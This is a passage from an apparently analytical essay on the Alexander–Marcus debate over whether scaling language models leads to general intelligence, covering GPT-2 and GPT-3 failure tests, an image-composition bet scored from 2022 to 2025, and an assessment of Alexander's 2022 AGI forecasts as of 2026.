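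He also examined the graphs for individual tasks in the paper's appendix. On a large share of them, including WiC, ANLI and most of the reading tests, he found that few-shot scores had mostly flattened by 175 billion parameters, well below specialized systems. On others, the scores jumped around so much that the trend could have been steep or nearly flat. He found more encouraging trends in translation, science questions and a few other areas. Since most tasks showed no clear trend toward human level, he concluded that few-shot prompting of larger models wasn't a route to general intelligence, though transformers might still form part of one if something else controlled them.

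*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* gives a different impression of the same results. It groups the tests and plots average scores against loss, and most groups improve at similar rates and in fairly straight lines. The exceptions are arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI. The two readings are compatible, because an average can rise steadily while scores on many of its tasks stall. A reply to *Predictions for GPT-N* suggested that flat scores might later jump, as those for arithmetic had. That was possible, but one could say the same of any flat line, and only a larger model could test it.

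Bad prompts could also explain flat scores. Branwen thought they had held GPT-3 back, and users later got much better results on arithmetic and WiC by rewording the prompts. So some of the scores in the paper measured OpenAI's prompts as much as its model, which weakens the case for a ceiling.

### From disappointment to orthodoxy

According to Branwen's *scaling hypothesis revisited*, written in 2022, most people at first agreed with nostalgebraist that the GPT-3 paper was a disappointment. Half a year later, after people had spent months trying GPT-3, the paper had won a Best Paper award and researchers were saying they had seen it coming. Branwen had been on the winning side, so he isn't a neutral witness, but others remember a similar turn. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalled in 2024 that around 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times as big, because progress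 depended on better algorithms, but that after the GPT-3 paper he knew exactly what he would do with one.

Nostalgebraist remained skeptical, and in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) he predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate all the routine language work anyone could imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them. But they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not. He expected them to get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning but to remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and he wrote that "little will come of it".

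He was right about the impact but wrong about the reasoning, which has improved and led to a great deal. His forecast is defensible only if read narrowly, as a claim about larger programs trained only to predict text. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure prediction would eventually hit limits, and they suggested adding images, learning goals from people, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good outputs. Later developers added these, so today's models don't test the narrower claim.

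### A brain-sized GPT

Alexander returned to the subject of size in his 2022 reply to Gary Marcus on Astral Codex Ten. Marcus had argued that GPT-2 was a monumental test, backed by vast resources, of whether a system can learn to think from data alone, and that so far the idea had failed. Alexander answered that the resources weren't vast compared with a brain's.

Alexander put the brain at 100 trillion parameters, roughly the number of connections between its neurons. That is about 67,000 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 570 times GPT-3's 175 billion. He rounded the models to 1 billion and 100 billion, and so described them as 100,000 and 1,000 times smaller than a brain. GPT-2 could sort of reason, but not very well, and GPT-3 was noticeably better. He thought it strange to conclude from this that no such model could ever match a brain.

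He called 100 trillion the "irresponsible" answer. The responsible one was that brain function doesn't map neatly onto a neural network, and that even if it did, nobody would know how to begin the calculation. A parameter is one number in a formula, while a connection between neurons is a living structure that changes over time, so one connection might be equivalent to less than one parameter or to a great many.

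His reply to Marcus holds up despite this uncertainty, because he only needed to show that failure at one size doesn't prove failure at every size. He imagined an ideal test containing every reasoning problem one might ask a human. If GPT-2 got 20% right and GPT-3 got 40%, he asked, why shouldn't some later GPT get 100%? This is a good argument against ruling out a perfect score, but it would be weak as a forecast, since two points fit a curve that levels off at 60% just as well as one that keeps rising.

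The brain comparison also ignores differences in experience. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, yet it reasoned worse than an adult. If size were the main reason, a larger network would need much less text to learn the same things. Otherwise, brains must have some other advantage, perhaps from seeing and handling the world, or from structure that evolution built in.

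The arithmetic results made Alexander feel some kinship with GPT more than they impressed him. He wrote that his own brain was in some sense a supercomputer, yet he had trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his head. GPT was also running on a supercomputer and slowly learning to multiply, and he saw it as another "trash heap of patterns" that could sometimes reason.

### What Alexander changed his mind about

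Alexander's explicit changes of mind were fairly small. He had retracted his claim that GPT-2 could never learn meter. In the 2022 post, he wrote that basically nobody had predicted programs that could switch between poetry and chess and still seem like a clever parlor trick. He said he would now believe almost anything about where such systems might end up. He thought that a lot of the evidence supported the scaling hypothesis and none had disproved it, but he put himself only near 50-50.

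Alexander introduced the June 2020 post as a collection of open questions rather than a revised timetable for AI. By 2022 he was giving probabilities for specific claims about language models, but those were new forecasts and don't show how much GPT-3 had changed his views.

The 2022 post contains a larger change that he didn't describe as one. The *Superintelligence FAQ* had taken for granted that AI would become as intelligent as a person. In the 2022 post, he reused the FAQ's argument about the short step from chimpanzees to humans to suggest how something like GPT-3 might reach that level.

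His view of what goals such a machine would have also changed. In January 2023 he wrote about "Simulators", an essay in which the pseudonymous AI researcher Janus argued that a model like GPT-3 continues a text in whatever way fits, playing whichever characters the text calls for. On this view it is neither an agent pursuing a goal nor an oracle trying to answer questions truthfully. It will continue medical advice as a doctor or a quack would, depending on which of them the opening sounds like. Such a model is very different from the FAQ's pi-calculating machine, but the FAQ's worry about goals remains, because a program with no aims of its own can still play a character who has them.

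## Failure tests, bets and the record of later models

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who disputed Alexander's view of GPT, tested these programs by looking for prompts they would get wrong. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which he published in The Gradient in January 2020, lists some of GPT-2's mistakes. Given the opening "I have four plates and put one cookie on each", GPT-2 gave the total number of cookies as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It correctly wrote that someone from Athens speaks fluent Greek, but it also wrote that someone from Hamburg speaks fluent English. Of five smaller places that Marcus tried, it got the language right only for Figueres, in Spain.

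Marcus credited GPT-2 with fluency, staying on topic and coping with typos, but he rejected the step from prediction to understanding. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever had said that perfectly predicting the next word would be equivalent to understanding, which is close to what Alexander argued with his P ≠ NP example. Marcus answered that people understand many sentences they didn't predict. Shakespeare's audience was probably surprised to hear someone compared to a summer's day but still understood the line. Someone who understands the sentence about the plates is keeping track of the cookies, which takes more than expecting a number to come next.

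This shows that prediction and understanding are different, but it doesn't refute the claim Alexander needed, which is that a program couldn't become very good at predicting such sentences without keeping track of the cookies.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 in the same way for *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which MIT Technology Review published in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so they ran about 150 examples through someone else's account and put them all online. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit decide to wear a bathing suit to court.

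### The rerun of June 2022

In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried the old prompts on a newer OpenAI model. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. He scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts that GPT-3 had failed. In the new answers, there were four cookies, the person from Hamburg spoke German, and the juice drinker survived. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit, but the answer acknowledged that it wasn't normal court attire, so Alexander gave it half a point.

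Some people suspected that OpenAI was correcting famous failures by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) had raised the question in March, after a trick question about Donald Trump's tweets began to get the same sensible answer every time. So Alexander tried a similar prompt alongside each of Marcus's, and concluded that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's examples by hand.

It is unclear whether the rerun tested the effect of size. Alexander called the new model "bigger" without naming it. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, identified it as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The latest model of that line in June 2022 was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI later said had learned from answers people wrote and from model answers that human raters gave top marks. OpenAI didn't publish the model's size, but an outside list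 puts GPT-3 and its close relatives at 175 billion parameters, with a question mark.

So the model was probably no larger than the original GPT-3, and its score of 4.5 out of six is evidence about the effect of extra training, with almost no bearing on size. The comparison with GPT-2 involves a model more than a hundred times as large, but the training had changed too. Alexander's results support his advice to wait a year or two if you don't like an AI's performance, but not his subtitle.

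Davis found another problem, which Marcus passed on. Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older models got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if newer models failed prompts that the older ones had passed. And because the programs' answers vary from one attempt to the next, retesting only the failures can show improvement where there is none. If a model has an even chance of getting any question right, it will fail about ten questions out of 20. If it is asked those ten again, it will get about five right, although the model hasn't changed.

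Luck of this kind probably can't explain the first set of results. GPT-2 had scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark of Marcus's, and at that rate a second try at nine failed prompts would yield about two right answers, not five to seven. Luck is a more plausible explanation for the second set, because GPT-3 was right more often to begin with. When Davis reran all the questions from the Technology Review article, he found a modest improvement, with fewer bizarre answers and some old mistakes corrected, but also some new mistakes.

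Alexander also reworded some of the failed prompts. GPT-3's successor had completed a prompt about someone from Trenton, New Jersey, by making them fluent in Spanish, and he pointed out that no American boasts to another of being fluent in English. When he asked for the person's most likely first language, its answer was English. He was right that the original prompt was a poor test of reasoning, but rewording just the prompts a model fails can only raise its score.

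### Better answers and world models

Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change" between them. He argued that the newer programs had been trained on more word sequences and could match more of them, but still had no model of the world. His most recent example came from Davis, who told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. Davis added the phrase "Let's think step by step", which people had just found to improve GPT-3's reasoning. GPT-3 answered that the burial would take a few hours and the birth of a new cow would take nine months.

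Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined on Astral Codex Ten because he expected the same thing. He had also conceded that fixing particular mistakes doesn't prove intelligence. For example, ELIZA, a keyword-matching chatbot from the 1960s, would greet you again if you said hello mid-conversation, and fixing that flaw would still have left it nothing like a mind.

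Alexander and Marcus agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Alexander claimed that whatever failure Marcus listed would soon disappear, and Marcus claimed that new failures of the same kind would always be easy to find. Both claims can be true, but neither settles whether the programs had a world model, since Alexander's test of a five-year-old showed that a child who has one makes such mistakes too.

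In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus set a broader test. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10, built just like GPT-3 but bigger, could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. This test is much harder to pass by fixing a list of known failures. But because the model must be built just like GPT-3, no system developed since could settle the question in Alexander's favor.

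### A hundred dollars on a llama

Alexander did make one bet about AI image generation, in June 2022, with a reader called Vitor. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description correctly. If he asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most such problems. Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal world model, and that solving them might be as hard as building a complete artificial mind. Vitor also said that Alexander, in a comment on the 2020 GPT-3 post, had expected GPT-like models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. None had appeared by then.

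They agreed on five prompts:

- in stained glass, a library where a raven with a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder
- in oils, a factory where a man is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a llama with a bell on its tail, carrying a child across a desert
- in 3D, a fox with lipstick on, held by an astronaut out in space
- as pixel art, a cathedral where a farmer has a red basketball in his hands

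On June 1, 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. If at least one of the ten was right in every detail for three of the prompts, Alexander would win $100. Gwern Branwen would judge any dispute.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His pictures came from Google's Imagen, which would not generate people, so he replaced the humans with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball pictures as correct, accepting a robot in a little hat as the farmer in the basketball picture.

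Many readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to grade the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts, and nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. This was a clever check, because someone who knows what a picture is meant to show can easily see it there. Alexander withdrew his claim, apologized to Vitor and added the episode to his public list of mistakes, according to *Edwin Chen*, a page in an archive of his blog.

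The scores moved slowly after that:

| Date | Model | Score out of 5 | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Branwen |

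In Surge AI's second check, none of DALL-E 3's ten llamas had a bell near its tail. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave it three, so the score still depended on the judge in late 2024. But Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding that the basketball was red enough given the picture's yellow tint.

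Vitor conceded too, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and made every announcement without consulting him. Alexander agreed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that he had behaved badly, and apologized.

### What the pictures say about text

The bet refuted Vitor's fairly strong claim that getting such scenes right might require solving AI as a whole, since a commercial product did it within three years. It is weaker evidence that model size was responsible for the improvement. Ramesh and others at OpenAI, describing DALL-E 3, traced much of the difficulty with prompts to the captions in the training data, which were often vague or wrong. When they trained models on detailed captions written by another program, the models followed prompts better, and this method doesn't require a larger model.

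Most of these programs weren't text predictors either. DALL-E 2 started from random noise and gradually turned it into a picture. GPT-4o is closer to Alexander's subject, because its image generator is built into a language model and produces a picture piece by piece, much as the model produces text. Its win fits his hunch that better handling of language would fix the pictures, but we can't tell from it what next-word prediction alone would have achieved.

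In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but said the win didn't mean much. Alexander had opened his post by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus argued that five prompts can't show mastery. The prompts had also been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

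The worry about public prompts seems to be mistaken in this case. A reader reported in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that GPT-4o did well at drawing new arrangements of colored blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. The same reader got many errors from a harder scene with a left-handed writer and a watch showing 3:20. Marcus's point about mastery stands, and Alexander himself had given an example of it. The model couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick holding a basketball, reading a newspaper about the bet and carrying a raven with a key. He compared this to a person who hears a long description once and can't remember all of it.

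In the same comments, Marcus restated his main claim of 2022, that "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". He had made a similar argument in February in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), where he wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. He is still right about hallucination, which Alexander included in his own June 2026 list of AI's remaining weaknesses. Reasoning has improved enormously, but not through size alone. His claim about reasoning still stands mainly because nobody continued with pure scaling.

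### The five forecasts

Alexander ended his June 2022 reply to Marcus with five probabilities. The last three concern whatever system most people first agree to call AGI, so they can't be settled until there is one.

| Forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning that is significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's admission | 97% | Came true |
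| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Open; close on ordinary questions, not on the worst mistakes |
| AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open; looks likely |
| It also involves no paradigm shift centered on symbolic systems that people deliberately add | 66% | Open; depends on how one counts tools |
| It involves no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | Open; disputed |

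Marcus also expected the 97% forecast to come true, so it did little to distinguish their views. In September 2025, he conceded in The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I* that earlier generations of GPT had made "impressive advancements", but wrote that progress had then slowed.

The slowdown he described didn't last. In July 2025 Alexander was still quoting the mathematician Terence Tao, who had likened working with an AI to advising a mediocre graduate student. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and can do research-level calculations in theoretical physics. Working as agents, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

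Alexander's prediction about everyday reasoning, which runs until 2030, is harder to score because he gave two standards that can produce different verdicts. The first was making few or no embarrassing errors, and the second, offered as an example, was beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. By July 2025, readers were finding that current models answered Marcus's old GPT-2 prompts correctly, including one that asks what follows if everyone in Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives there. Today's models would very probably beat a ten-year-old on such questions, though nobody seems to have run the comparison. But Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026 that AI's usefulness is rising faster than its "floor for common sense", meaning the stupidest mistake it ever makes. A system that proves theorems but occasionally does something no child would do meets the second standard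 and fails the first.

### Has AGI arrived, and would it count?

Some people think the condition for the last three forecasts has already been met. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, describes an article in *Nature* by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that human-level machine intelligence exists by any reasonable criteria, if general intelligence means breadth and depth rather than perfection. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan making a similar claim. Alexander disagrees. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and in June 2026 he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. His forecasts required most people to agree, and they clearly don't.

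If today's systems did count, the 90% forecast would be correct, since they are large neural networks that begin by learning to predict text. Marcus had objected that "descendant" was too loose a word. He said that a system that was half GPT and half hand-built symbolic reasoner would also qualify, and that each side would claim it as its own.

The remaining two forecasts were the ones he cared about, and he offered to bet on both. He put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, against Alexander's 60%, and the chance that it needed symbol manipulation at 80%, against what he took to be Alexander's 34%. That last figure is slightly off. Alexander's forecasts nest inside one another, so his numbers divide up as follows:

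- 10%: AGI doesn't descend from this kind of deep learning
- 24%: it does, but with a shift toward added symbolic systems
- 26%: it does, with some other paradigm shift
- 40%: it does, with no further shift

So Alexander gave 24% to a symbolic shift within the deep learning line, plus whatever part of the 10% he thought would involve symbols. He thought AGI would more likely than not need a new idea, which makes him much more open to new ideas than the subtitle about size suggests.

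Whether reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tool use amount to such a shift depends on what one compares them with. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, from February 2025, treats them as extensions. It describes reasoning models as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, which do better because they can check their own work. Alexander's wording favors this reading. He allowed for sensors, actuators and longer attention windows, and said the AGI's "brain" shouldn't differ from the AIs of 2022 much more than those differed from the AIs of 2015. That allows for a lot of change, since the transformer was invented between those years. Training on human feedback was already in use when he wrote, so it can't count as a further shift.

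In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander lists chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as a landmark discovery of 2024. But when he estimates how often revolutions as big as the language model occur, he counts nine years since the last one, which dates it to the transformer. He evidently regards chain of thought as an important advance within the same paradigm.

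Marcus's 2022 definition supports the opposite conclusion. He said it would be a paradigm shift if developers made the language model one component of a larger system, with a memory for storing and looking up symbolic statements. An agent that writes and runs programs, saves notes to files and reads them back comes fairly close. By that definition, tool use counts against the 66% forecast as well as the 40% one, although the network learned to use the tools and nobody wrote its reasoning rules by hand. Reinforcement learning is also a bigger departure from what Alexander defended in 2019 than he acknowledges, because it rewards a model for reaching the right answer, regardless of what text a person would have been likely to write.

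The extension reading fits the wording of the 40% forecast better, but Alexander may still lose the forecast under that reading. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that developers are training useful skills into models one at a time because models can't efficiently learn what a particular job requires while doing it. If AGI in Alexander's sense requires a new method of learning on the job, he will lose the forecast however one classifies the advances made so far.
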